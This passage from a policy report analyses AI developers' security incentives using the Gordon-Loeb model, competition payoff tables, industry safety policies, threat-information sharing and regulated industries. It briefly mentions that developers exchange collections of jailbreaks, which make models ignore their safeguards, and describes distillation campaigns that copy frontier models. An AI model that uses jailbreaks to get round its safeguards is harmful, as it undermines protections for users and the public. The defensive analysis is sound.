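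Lelarge (2012), in *Coordination in Network Security Games*, extended the result to every S(z) that is "log-convex", meaning that each further dollar removes no larger a percentage of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. Layered defenses often work this way if the company buys the best-value layers first. To prove the result, let R be the expected loss that remains when the company spends the optimal amount, z. The last dollar spent reduces the expected loss by one dollar, which is a share 1/R of the remaining loss. Every earlier dollar removed at least that share, so the original expected loss must have been at least R × e^(z/R). Spending as a fraction of the original expected loss is therefore at most (z/R) × e^(−z/R), which never exceeds 1/e.

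In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson showed that the limit does not apply to every curve that meets Gordon and Loeb's basic conditions, a question they had left open. Some of these curves call for spending up to 50 percent of the expected loss, and others call for nearly 100 percent if one technical condition is relaxed. Hausken had published counterexamples earlier, but they departed further from the original model. In *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), Gordon, Loeb and a colleague accepted that the limit may not apply when Lelarge's assumptions do not hold.

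The best amount for a company to spend on security could be close to its whole expected loss. If spending $900 million would eliminate a $1 billion expected loss, with every dollar contributing equally, each dollar would save about $1.11, so the company should spend the full $900 million.

The exceptions matter for AI because some of the strongest protections, such as an isolated facility, do little good until they are complete. The 37 percent rule is therefore a poor guide to what a company should spend to reach SL4 or SL5, the levels meant to stop state attackers. But no company gains by spending more than its whole expected loss. If SL5 cost the company in the example $2 billion, the company would be better off without it, even if SL5 removed the risk entirely.

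Gordon and Loeb also found that a company may be right to spend little or nothing on protecting its most exposed information. In one of their examples, protection is worth the money only if an attack's chance of success is between about 10 and 70 percent. Below that range the information is already safe enough, and above it protection costs too much for what it achieves. One example they give of highly exposed information is corporate plans that can leak through many employees and business contacts. An AI developer's research secrets fit that description well, so the developer might reasonably protect its model weights but do little to protect those secrets, even if protecting both would be better for the country.

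### When most of the harm falls on others

Supporters of mandatory standards stress that a theft may cost outsiders more than it costs the developer. Economists call a harm or benefit that falls on others an externality, and the same example can show how much it matters. Suppose a theft would also cost other people $45 billion. The total loss is then $50 billion, and the best spending for everyone together is $900 million:

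| | Company considers only its own loss | Company considers everyone's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on extra security | $216 million | $900 million |
| Chance of theft | 6.3% | 2% |
| Company's expected cost, including security | $532 million | $1,000 million |
| Expected loss to others | $2,846 million | $900 million |
| Total | $3,379 million | $1,900 million |

A law requiring the higher level of security would add about $468 million to the company's expected costs and save others about $1.95 billion. The company would not choose that level voluntarily, even if it fully understood the danger.

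In 2015, Gordon, Loeb and colleagues extended their model to include harm to others in *Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms*. They showed that counting this harm raises the best level of spending by at most 37 percent of the expected harm to others. In the example, that ceiling is about $3.3 billion and the actual increase is $684 million. So even very large harm to others does not justify unlimited spending, and a government could set its requirement too high.

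Courts could also close part of the gap by making the company pay for harm to others. *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance*, another extension of the model, uses legal cases to estimate how much of the cost of this harm courts already make companies pay. If the company in the example expected to pay half of the $45 billion, it would spend about $642 million, most of the way to $900 million. But few companies could pay damages on that scale, and a company has little reason to care about damages beyond the amount that would bankrupt it.

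### What the model leaves out

Gordon and Loeb wrote that their model was "not intended to cover protection of national/public assets" or catastrophic losses. They assumed that a company treats a 1 percent chance of losing $100 million as equal to a certain loss of $1 million. People facing a catastrophe usually pay more than the expected loss to avoid it, so the $900 million in the example could be too low for a theft that threatened many lives.

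The biggest practical problem is that nobody knows the curve relating security spending to risk. Willemson saw no reason to think that either of Gordon and Loeb's families of curves matches a real defense. Suppose security spending in the example were only a tenth as effective, so that halving the risk took $1 billion instead of $100 million. The company would then spend nothing extra and accept a 20 percent chance of theft, while the best amount for everyone would rise to about $2.2 billion. The company and the public would disagree much more about how much to spend, even though neither had changed its view of the harm.

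However, money spent on the required measures would be wasted if they did not work at all. Uncertainty about the curve is therefore a stronger argument for testing defenses with skilled attackers than for any particular level of spending.

The original model also has a fixed chance of attack. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) instead lets attackers choose how much to invest. This is closer to what a frontier developer faces, since a more capable model is worth more effort to steal. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) allows for attacks that come in bursts, which a budget based on a constant attack rate would handle badly.

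Senior managers and the head of security may also disagree about security, a conflict that Gordon and Loeb left out. A manager rewarded for releasing models quickly might spend less than the $216 million that would be best for the company itself.

### How competition lowers spending

In the earlier two-company example, each company either adopted a safeguard or didn't. When companies choose how much to spend on security, competition can also lead them to spend too little. Suppose two identical developers each face the risks in that example. Security work also delays their releases, so a developer loses a dollar of profit to its rival for every dollar it spends on security beyond what the rival spends.

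Each extra dollar of security now effectively costs a company two dollars. Whatever its rival does, the company's best choice is to spend about $124 million instead of $216 million, and its chance of theft rises from 6.3 to 8.9 percent. The table shows each company's expected cost in millions of dollars, so lower numbers are better:

| | Rival spends $216 million | Rival spends $124 million |
|---|---|---|
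| **Company spends $216 million** | Company 532, rival 532 | Company 625, rival 478 |
| **Company spends $124 million** | Company 478, rival 625 | Company 571, rival 571 |

Both companies end up in the bottom right corner, where each is $38 million worse off than if both had spent $216 million. An enforced standard requiring both to spend $216 million would save each company that $38 million because neither would fall behind the other. It would also reduce the expected loss to others by about $1.2 billion per company.

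The same figures suggest why a developer might sincerely ask for binding rules and still oppose strict ones. Both companies would gain from any shared standard up to about $347 million. Above that, each would be worse off than in the race, although the best level for everyone is $900 million. A company's support for regulation is therefore weak evidence that it would accept as much security as the public needs.

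A break-in at one AI company may also make a break-in at another easier, because frontier developers share software, contractors and cloud providers. Lelarge found that companies connected in this way always invest too little from society's point of view, because some of the benefit of each one's spending goes to the others. Even if each would invest more once the others did, they may all keep investing too little while they wait for one another. Lentso (2025), in a thesis on two connected firms, found that free-riding also led to underinvestment and that it persisted when the firms learned from experience.

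How strict a law has to be depends on why companies spend little on security. If they are only waiting for one another to spend more, a public standard that they all trust might be enough. If each can gain by cheating, as in the table, the standard needs inspections and penalties.

Competition can also increase security spending. *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance* allows for defenses that divert attackers to other targets. If thieves choose the less protected of two similar models, each developer has a reason to protect its model better than the other does. Diverting attackers probably works better against criminals than against a large state, which has the resources to attack every leading developer at once.

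No public study appears to have measured how much profit frontier developers lose when security slows them down. If the loss is small, the argument that racing leads them to underinvest in security is weak. The argument that they underinvest because others bear some of the harm from a breach would be unaffected.

### What companies have promised

METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reported in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that twelve companies had published safety policies for their most capable models by December 2025. Eleven of the policies covered the security of model weights, and eight gave conditions under which the company would stop developing a model.

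Some of these policies leave a lot of room for judgment. For example, the version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework that METR reviewed required "appropriate security controls" during the development of models that could significantly increase existing risks of severe harm.

Anthropic's policy provides the clearest evidence about competition. Its original Responsible Scaling Policy defined capability levels and the safety and security measures each required. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company had promised to pause development and release if it could not put the measures in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026, arguing that some of the old commitments make sense only if other developers match them, because it could otherwise fall behind and leave the lead to less careful companies (Anthropic 2026). GovAI lists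 a RAND security level among the measures affected.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, begins with recommendations for the whole industry and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defense of the February change, Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic points out that the company had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. Karnofsky also acknowledges that many people had understood the policy as more binding.

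This is close to the reasoning in the payoff table, and it comes from a company in the race. But it is the company's account of its own motives, and a company that simply found its promises too expensive could say the same. The change weakens the case for relying on voluntary commitments under either explanation. If competition drove the change, a shared rule might have preserved the promise, and if Anthropic just changed its mind, nothing outside the company could have stopped it.

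### How secure the companies are

In early December 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the level meant to stop criminal groups and disgruntled employees. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the report to two people familiar with the matter. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that neither was fully at SL3. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the companies could do much more and should be required to.

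Anthropic disputed the report's description of the assessments, saying that RAND had carried them out without access to Anthropic's internal systems. This is a fair objection to the exact rating, because the difference between SL2 and SL3 depends largely on internal controls that outsiders cannot see.

In a risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that its security was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. It described two kinds of attacker as "out of scope" for its current safeguards: sophisticated insiders, and state attackers who combine several previously unknown software flaws. The company added that no frontier developer could stop such attackers yet and that it was investing heavily to be able to do so.

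Smaller attackers have also succeeded. In September, CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reported that researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, had broken into OpenAI. The case suggests that AI is making skilled intrusion cheaper, which in the model raises the chance of theft at every level of spending. A budget that was adequate a year ago may therefore no longer be enough. The case is not evidence that the researchers could have copied OpenAI's weights, which is much harder than entering its systems.

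Former employees have given few public accounts of security at the companies, and most are old. Ladish, who left Anthropic in 2022, estimated as an outsider in February 2024 that most AI companies were between SL2 and SL3. Ladish thought their incentives might get them to SL3, and in some cases to SL4, but not to SL5. Ladish guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget, and called the result a "tragedy of the commons", in which companies that paid for it would fall behind those that did not. Nearly three years later, the reported ratings are still close to SL3. The two estimates used different methods, so comparing them does not measure how much security improved, but they are consistent with Ladish's view of how far incentives would take the companies.

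The best argument that AI companies have enough reason to protect themselves is that self-interest has already improved their security a lot. In early 2022, according to Ladish, Anthropic's security team was two people working on it part-time. By February 2024, without any law requiring it, the team had grown to a few dozen people under an experienced security chief from Google, and the company planned to double it. Companies also have to defend better models against better attackers, so they can do a lot of work without their security rating changing.

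A company can also have good reasons to protect itself and still have poor security. Ladish describes how Chinese hackers stole plans for the F-35 fighter aircraft, whose intellectual property alone had cost the United States more than $50 billion. The government badly wanted to protect those plans, but the hackers got in through contractors with weaker defenses. AI companies also depend on many suppliers and face some of the same attackers, so weak defenses at suppliers may explain part of their poor security.

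Strong security is hard to build, which is a reason to start early, but market incentives tend to act late. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025), written after a workshop with 20 participants, says that stopping the most capable attackers would probably take years and require measures far beyond what leading developers were doing. The paper calls for this protection to be in place before AI agents can rapidly improve AI systems to catastrophic abilities, because a stolen copy could then keep improving after the theft. A company that waits for costly thefts before raising its security budget would miss that deadline.

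Difficulty is also a weaker excuse at SL3, which Gekker and colleagues thought companies could reach in about a year with private money. If two of the richest developers still fall short of it, the reason is more likely to be haste or weak incentives than a lack of means. But the evidence for a shortfall at SL3 is less certain, because it depends on reviews from outside the companies, and "at or just below" could mean that one of them has reached it. The gap above SL3 is much better established, since Anthropic admits that it cannot yet stop the strongest attackers. At those higher levels, the companies face a harder technical problem, and avoiding their own losses may never justify the cost.

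## Does voluntary information sharing work?

If a company's own losses would never justify the cost of strong security, the government can help by lowering that cost. Information sharing could do this cheaply, because one company pays to find out how an attacker works and the others can block the same attacker without repeating the research. The US government has spent a decade trying to organize such sharing in other industries, but its main automated program has lost most of its members.

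### What companies gain by sharing and by holding back

*Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models companies that benefit both from their own security spending and from part of what others learn. In the model, sharing lets each company reach a given level of security for less money, and each responds by spending less. They may end up more or less secure than before, depending on whether the benefit of the shared information outweighs the effect of the spending cuts. The model also predicts that, without an added incentive, each company will try to use the others' information without sharing its own.

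The two developers from the earlier example can show why. Leave aside the race to release models, so that each developer acting alone spends $216 million on extra security and faces a 6.3 percent chance of theft. Suppose that if a company shares what it learns, each dollar it spends on security also does its rival as much good as 50 cents of the rival's own spending. If both share, each needs to spend only $144 million to be as safe as before. The table shows each company's expected cost in millions of dollars, including losses from theft, so lower numbers are better:

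| | Rival shares | Rival withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **Company shares** | Company 460, rival 460 | Company 532, rival 424 |
| **Company withholds** | Company 424, rival 532 | Company 532, rival 532 |

A company saves another $36 million by withholding if its rival shares, and gains nothing by sharing if its rival withholds. If disclosure has even a small downside, such as a lawsuit or a hint to the rival about unreleased technology, withholding is the better choice whatever the rival does. Both companies then withhold, and each pays $72 million more than if both had shared.

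Small, closed groups are more likely to avoid this outcome than large, open ones. A few companies that deal with each other for years can notice a member that never contributes and cut it off, which is much harder in a program with hundreds of members.

In the example, the companies use the shared information to save money, so the chance of theft is 6.3 percent whether or not they share. Outsiders who would suffer from a theft are no safer. Sharing would protect them if it supplied knowledge that the companies could not buy, such as secret intelligence, or if a legal standard stopped the companies from cutting their security budgets. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) reached a more hopeful result. In its model, good security attracts customers, and companies that share more also invest more.

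### The decline of the government's automated program

CISA's Automated Indicator Sharing program (AIS), which began in 2016, is a large, open system. A participant signs an agreement and connects a server, and the program then passes indicators, such as the address of a malicious website, between computers in real time. Participants pay nothing, while CISA spends about $1 million a month. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, or DHS OIG, has audited the program repeatedly. The yearly figures come from DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025):

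| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 30 | 74 | No figure |
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10.3 million |

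Non-federal participants include companies, states, foreign partners and ISACs. An ISAC can pass what it receives to its members, so AIS reaches more organizations than the table shows. Even so, it lost 65 percent of its participants between 2020 and 2024.

The number of indicators is a poor measure of the program's health because it depends so heavily on single contributors. The number collapsed in 2022 after one federal agency, which had supplied about 9 million, stopped sharing. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, quoted an earlier audit that attributed the agency's departure to "unspecified security concerns". The recovery in 2024 came mainly from one private cybersecurity platform that joined in March and added more than 4 million indicators to each of two collections. Without that platform, the 2024 total would have been below 2.3 million.

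Participants had started leaving before the large contributor did. Their number halved in 2021, when the program was still sharing almost 10 million indicators. The auditors blamed CISA for having no strategy to recruit and keep organizations that supply data. The auditors had also criticized the quality of the information for years. DHS OIG (2020) attributed the lack of improvement partly to a shortage of staff and partly to how few participants shared anything with CISA, which fits the model's prediction. DHS OIG (2022) again found limited progress on quality, although membership had grown in the period it examined. According to Mondaq, a legal commentary site, a joint report by several inspectors general also criticized AIS for offering only a single feed of all threats, so a bank could not request only those relevant to banks.

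Fear of lawsuits and commercial rivals cannot explain the whole decline. Federal agencies have neither problem, and a 2016 White House memorandum told them to take part, yet the number taking part fell from 52 to 18. The 2015 sharing law was also in full force throughout the decline. A more likely explanation is that the feed was not worth the trouble, although the private participants who spoke to the auditors called AIS useful. Only 10 of the 135 participants the auditors approached gave feedback, and satisfied users may have been more willing to reply.

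CISA has since worked on a new platform that gives more context for each indicator. In 2025, it agreed to evaluate whether AIS was worth keeping, and it expected to finish by June 30, 2026.

### Why defense contractors kept sharing

The Defense Department's exchange with its contractors has attracted more members than AIS. It started as a pilot in the late 2000s and had about 1,000 member companies by 2024, when AIS had 87 non-federal participants. When a member reports an attack to the department's Cyber Crime Center, analysts there remove the company's name, study the attacker's methods and send their findings to the other members. Companies can also talk to the analysts directly, and those with security clearances can receive classified warnings.

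Several differences could explain the better record. Defense contractors face many of the same foreign intelligence services, so one company's experience is more likely to be relevant to another. Members receive human analysis as well as automated indicators. They also want to stay on good terms with their largest customer.

The exchange is also partly mandatory, because defense contracts require companies that handle sensitive defense information to report cyber incidents to the department within 72 hours. The department therefore receives some information from companies that would rather not share it, and the voluntary program adds to what these reports provide. AIS has no mandatory reports to draw on.

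However, the membership figures make the program look more successful than it is. Tens of thousands of contractors can apply, so most have not joined, and some of the growth probably came from looser entry rules. The figures also don't measure whether the exchange keeps spies out. In early 2018, hackers working for the Chinese government stole 614 gigabytes of data on undersea warfare from a Navy contractor. Officials did not name the contractor, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was a member.

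### What happened when the 2015 law lapsed

The 2015 sharing law expired on September 30, 2025, so companies had to decide whether to keep sharing without its protection from lawsuits and antitrust claims. According to Inside Privacy, a legal blog, Congress revived it on November 12 in the bill that reopened the federal government, but only until January 30, 2026. The law then lapsed again for a few days. An extension signed on February 3 renewed it until September 30, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026).

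A third extension prevented another gap in October. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* that the extension moved the law's expiry date to December 11. As of December 5, 2026, the law was in force with six days left.

Sharing remained legal during the lapses, but the law no longer protected new sharing. Before the first lapse, experts warned that companies would stop sharing. FDD's *Cyber information sharing must be fixed* (2026) reports that some companies said they would continue, while others declined to say.

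A year later, Michael Daniel had not seen "too much change", according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence. His account is useful because he wants Congress to renew the law, which would have given him a reason to report a collapse. But he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organizations from starting to share. Established members already have contracts, habits and lawyers who know the arrangements. Many AI companies are newcomers, so the experience of Daniel's members may not apply to them.

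The lapse was a poor experiment in other ways. It lasted only six weeks, and companies could expect Congress to restore the law. One Senate bill would have protected them retroactively. The federal government was shut down for the same six weeks, so the shutdown could also explain any drop in reports to agencies. Daniel also noticed fewer alerts from CISA over the year, which he attributed to cuts in staff and funding. The latest audit of AIS only runs through 2024, so it has no figures for the lapse.

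Industry groups still think the law matters, and 35 of them have pressed Congress to extend it (DiMolfetta, *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections*, 2026). In their letter, they argue that how quickly defenders share information depends on legal certainty (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). This claim is narrower and more believable than the prediction that sharing would stop. If a company's lawyers need three days to approve a warning, the attacker has three more days to use the same method elsewhere.

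Members of both parties support a long extension, but Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has blocked it. He wants to attach a ban on officials pressuring social media companies to restrict speech. The House has passed a defense bill that includes an extension until 2035, and the industry groups want the final version to keep that extension.

### The loss of a protected place to talk

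The clearest case of companies withholding information came when the Department of Homeland Security closed the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) in March 2025. The department had created it in 2006 so that companies, trade groups and agencies could discuss weaknesses. CIPAC was exempt from the federal law that requires advisory committees to meet in public and open their records, and participants also relied on it to reduce their antitrust risk.

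After CIPAC closed, oil and gas leaders refused to give the government a cybersecurity working group's findings and canceled a spring meeting. FDD says the leaders no longer knew what they could safely share. FDD campaigns for stronger legal protections, so it has an interest in this account being believed, but the episode involves specific findings that companies withheld. The evidence from the lapse is mostly predictions and general impressions.

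The 2015 law does not fill this gap even when it is in force, because CIPAC covered conversations about more than threats and defenses. For example, if several AI companies met with the NSA to compare their plans for reaching SL5, much of the discussion would concern budgets, buildings and suppliers. A cautious lawyer might doubt that the law covered all of it.

The planned replacement is the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience, or ANCHOR. In February 2026, FDD wrote that companies had received no confirmation that ANCHOR would offer the same legal protections. One official said that all 15 industry councils concerned had received a briefing, but several of their representatives said they had heard little or nothing concrete. A new forum without the old exemptions would let participants meet again but would not make it legally safer for them to share information.

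### What AI companies share with one another

Frontier AI developers' main channel for sharing information is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded nonprofit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 it announced a voluntary agreement to exchange information about models' flaws, their dangerous abilities, and attempts to gain unauthorized access to them. The Forum's small size is an advantage because the six companies can see who contributes.

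The Frontier Model Forum has also tried to make disclosure less risky for its members. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) explains that recipients may use what they learn only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving their defenses or planning for incidents. A member that describes an attack on its training systems therefore has some assurance that a rival will not use the details to build a better product. This assurance is limited because engineers cannot forget a useful idea and the member could rarely prove misuse.

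The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* says that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, safety protocols and collections of "jailbreaks", or ways to make a model ignore its safeguards. The Forum has used this material to develop resources for countering biological and cyber misuse. Much of this helps companies stop customers from misusing their models, which is a different task from preventing theft of the model weights.

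Sharing information about distillation is closer to self-defense. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that, according to people familiar with the matter, the three companies were using the Forum to detect attempts to copy their models. The three rivals have an unusually good reason to cooperate against distillation, because a Chinese competitor that copies one company's model can take customers from all three.

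The Forum covers only part of the route that distillers use. The September advisory from NSA, CISA and FBI recommends a comparison of records that would also include cloud platforms and the services that resell access to many models. The Forum includes three large cloud companies, but it doesn't include the resellers or the developer of Grok, one of the models on the agencies' list. The Forum plans to try sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers.

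Other groups are building their own channels. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) reported in August that the Open Secure AI Alliance planned a Shared AI Findings Exchange. Counting the Forum and the government's planned AI-ISAC, AI companies could soon have three places to send the same warning. Chris Meserole, the Forum's director, asked Congress to strengthen existing channels instead of creating new ones. That would favor the Forum, but Meserole also asked Congress to value useful signals over volume, and the history of AIS supports that request.

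Meserole (2026) testified in *The AI Security Landscape* that many frontier developers also have their own voluntary channels for sharing information with federal agencies, including CAISI. Meserole did not specify how often developers use these channels or what they have reported. A warning sent privately to one agency helps other developers only if the agency passes it on.

Even companies that want to cooperate still have legal doubts. Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what antitrust and export control law allow companies to share, and on when the public could obtain information they give to agencies. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) describes a proposed bill to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security. Daniel thinks a good lawyer could fit much of what AI companies need into the 2015 law's existing definitions,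 but would like Congress to add distillation explicitly. In a November report, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported experts' concern that uncertainty about liability is a key reason for reluctance to share information about AI tools.

Congress could also make some sharing compulsory. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) mentions cloud providers and cybersecurity firms as companies that could be required to share. Such a requirement would fit the problem of distillation, because cloud providers carry some of the traffic and may have little reason of their own to search it for outputs stolen from another company. But officials cannot easily tell when a company is withholding something it found, and having to report every finding would give companies less reason to look.

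### Whether sharing stops attacks

Distillation offers a rough test of whether the AI companies' cooperation works, and the cooperation did not stop it in its first months. The advisory says that Moonshot AI extracted a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, two months after Bloomberg reported the sharing. Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by the middle of the year. The cooperation may have reduced the copying or made it more expensive, but nobody has published an estimate of how much copying would have happened otherwise.

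The distillers' methods may limit how much sharing helps. According to the agencies, the distillers' software switches automatically to another route when a developer blocks one, so a shared list of suspicious accounts may be out of date within hours. Descriptions of how the campaigns behave, such as new accounts that immediately run at maximum usage, should remain useful for longer, but each company has to build its own detector and accept that it will sometimes block honest customers.

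There is even less public evidence on whether sharing helps against attacks on the companies' networks. The Frontier Model Forum says that its first year of sharing led to "concrete safety and security improvements", but does not say how many intrusions members detected or prevented. It may have good reasons to keep the details secret, but it could publish how many warnings led a member to find an attacker, without naming the member or the method.

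Claims about the 2015 law have the same weakness. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, writes that the law has "demonstrably strengthened" US cyber defenses, and points to the legal confidence it gave companies to share. That explains why companies might share more, but doesn't show that they suffered fewer breaches as a result. GAO found that seven federal agencies had written the procedures the law required, but this doesn't show whether security improved. The AIS audits count participants and indicators, without separating indicators that stopped a theft from those that arrived after the attacker had moved on.

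A fair test would track individual warnings and measure how many companies found the attacker, how quickly they acted, and whether they acted before the attacker took any data. Comparing members of a sharing group with outsiders would be easier but less reliable, because companies that join may already take security more seriously.

Even very good information sharing would miss some of the thefts that matter most. Sharing helps when an attacker uses the same method on several targets and at least one of them notices. But a state that has found an unknown flaw may use it against only one developer. Similarly, no other company could have warned Google about Linwei Ding, because he stole only from Google.

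## Have mandatory standards made other industries more secure?

When a state attacks only one company, that company's own defenses have to stop it, and mandatory standards are one way to strengthen them. The United States has tried binding security rules in several industries, including power companies, chemical plants, hospitals and pipelines. Their history shows fairly clearly how such rules go wrong. How often the rules have stopped an attacker is less clear, because few researchers have measured it, and those who tried mostly studied ordinary crime.

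### What RAND's comparison can show

Mitch and colleagues examine security rules for electricity, nuclear power, chemicals, health records, payment cards, and cloud services for federal agencies, along with two sets of rules for government contractors. They list these eight regimes but count seven in their text. They picked the cases for variety. The government runs some of the regimes, and industry runs or helps run the rest. The regimes also differ in whether they protect buildings or data, and in whether they bind a whole industry or only companies that want government business. All of them apply mainly to private organizations in the United States, so Congress could borrow from them for an AI law.

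Mitch and colleagues found that compliance was less widespread and security gaps were more common where a regime had a weak regulator, poor requirements, unreliable checks or weak enforcement.

This finding is mostly about compliance. A company can follow every rule and still lose its data if the rules are poor or the attacker is good enough. Mitch and colleagues acknowledge that there is too little public data on the regulated companies' security to say which approach protects best. They also studied only regulated industries, so they had no unregulated industry for comparison.

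Their 17 interviews do not fill that gap. In early 2025, they spoke to people from the federal government, the AI industry and cybersecurity, mainly about which protections AI companies find hardest to adopt and where the government could help. Relatively few interviewees worked at AI companies at the time, and some federal officials were reluctant to talk while a new administration was settling in.

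### Power companies and chemical plants

In 1965 a power failure in Ontario cut off electricity to more than 30 million people in Canada and the northeastern United States. The industry responded by creating the organization now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which wrote voluntary standards for keeping the grid running. Some companies never fully followed them. After the grid's largest blackout, in 2003, NERC asked Congress for authority to make companies comply, and a 2005 law let it penalize those that broke the standards. The industry still drafts the standards, but a federal regulator now approves and can enforce them.

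This case is evidence against relying on voluntary compliance. One careless power company can cut off electricity to its neighbors, so power companies had an obvious reason to press each other to improve, but in almost four decades they could not get everyone to comply. AI companies have less to lose from one another's carelessness and even less influence over one another.

The electric grid's experience is weaker evidence that binding rules keep attackers out. The 2003 blackout began with overgrown trees and a failed alarm system, not an attack, and Congress wanted a reliable grid as much as a secure one. Cyberattacks rarely cause blackouts anywhere, so a period without such a blackout does little to show that the rules work. Congressional auditors also found in 2019 that NERC's mandatory cybersecurity standards still did not fully cover the practices that a leading standards body recommended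 (cited in Mitch et al.).

The chemical program, by contrast, had flexible rules but outdated advice. It covered only sites that held certain quantities of dangerous chemicals, and set 18 outcomes for them to achieve, such as deterring theft and securing computer systems. Each site examined its own weaknesses and proposed a security plan, which government inspectors helped refine. A university building could meet the standard by controlling who came through its doors, whereas a rigid rule might have required a fence around the campus.

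Outcome-based rules need almost as much upkeep as detailed ones, although they are meant to last longer without revision. Plants still needed guidance on what inspectors would accept, but by 2020 the Department of Homeland Security had not reviewed or updated its cybersecurity guidance for more than a decade, and some plants thought it no longer applied to them.

The program's legal authority expired in 2023, and CISA could no longer enforce it. CISA's inspectors also lost the right to inspect plants, so they could not check whether security slipped once the rules were gone.

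### Health records

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) requires more than a million organizations, including US hospitals, doctors and insurers, to protect patients' records. Between 2010 and 2023, the number of federal investigators fell by 30 percent, to only 60 at one point, while breaches and complaints rose sharply. At that level, each investigator would have been responsible for more than 16,000 organizations.

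For years the health department relied mainly on organizations to assess themselves, and seldom audited any without a complaint or breach report. When it began auditing a sample regardless of complaints or breaches, it found widespread violations, and many organizations lacked basic safeguards for electronic records. The Defense Department had a similar experience with contractors that vouched for their own security. In a 2024 review, the health department's inspector general criticized its audits as too narrow to show whether electronic records were safe.

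These audits show that even basic measures can go undone when the law requires them but no one regularly checks. Some violations came from a lack of skill more than unwillingness, since small medical practices told auditors they struggled to carry out the required risk assessments.

The rise in breaches is weaker evidence against the law. Hospitals moved their records from paper to computers during the same period, which gave thieves far more to steal at once, and breaches might have risen even faster without HIPAA. Kesari (2022) tried to isolate the effect of California's 2016 revision of its breach notification rules by studying complaints of medical identity theft. These complaints measure harm to patients, which depends both on how well hospitals guard records and on what criminals do with the ones they steal.

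### How payment card scanners missed planted flaws

Visa, Mastercard and other card companies wrote a security standard for everyone who handles card payments. No federal law requires it, but banks demand proof of compliance from shops that want to accept cards. Most online shops provide that proof by filling in a questionnaire and passing a remote scan every three months. Only large merchants need an auditor to visit.

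Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, tested the scans by building a fake online shop with 35 known flaws, 29 of which a remote scan could in principle find. They used six scanning services, four of them approved by the card industry's council. After each scan, they fixed only what the service required and asked for another scan, until the shop passed.

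| Service | Approved by the council | Price | Flaws found, out of 29 | Flaws left when the shop passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner 2 | Yes | $2,190 a year | 21 | 7 |
| Scanner 1 | Yes | $2,995 a year | 17 | 18 |
| Scanner 4 | Yes | $495 a year | 17 | 18 |
| Scanner 5 | Yes | $250 a year | 16 | 15 |
| Scanner 6 | No | $59 a quarter | 16 | 20 |
| Scanner 3 | No | $67 a month | 7 | 25 |

All six services certified a shop that still had serious flaws. The services had noticed some of these flaws and let them pass, and the council's rules did not require shops to fix three of the 29 flaws. But none of the services noticed that an attacker could send commands to the shop's database through its login forms. The most expensive service found only one more flaw than the $250 one.

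The researchers then checked 1,203 real shopping sites with their own, less intrusive tool. They found that 86 percent had at least one flaw that should have disqualified them.

This is unusually good evidence about checking, because the researchers knew which flaws were there to find. It does not show that the standard is useless, since the fake shop needed more than 20 repairs to pass the best scanner. But it needed only a handful to pass the worst, so the same rule produced very different amounts of security depending on who checked it. The services may have improved since the test, and the researchers did not examine on-site audits. Audited companies can fail too, however. The retailer Target had been certified as compliant before it lost the details of 40 million cards in 2013.

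Each shop also chooses and pays for its own scanner, so a shop that only wants the certificate can avoid the thorough ones. The FRONTIER Act's ban on financial ties between AI companies and their auditors would remove some conflicts of interest, but this one would remain if AI companies could still pick their auditors.

### Cloud services and pipelines

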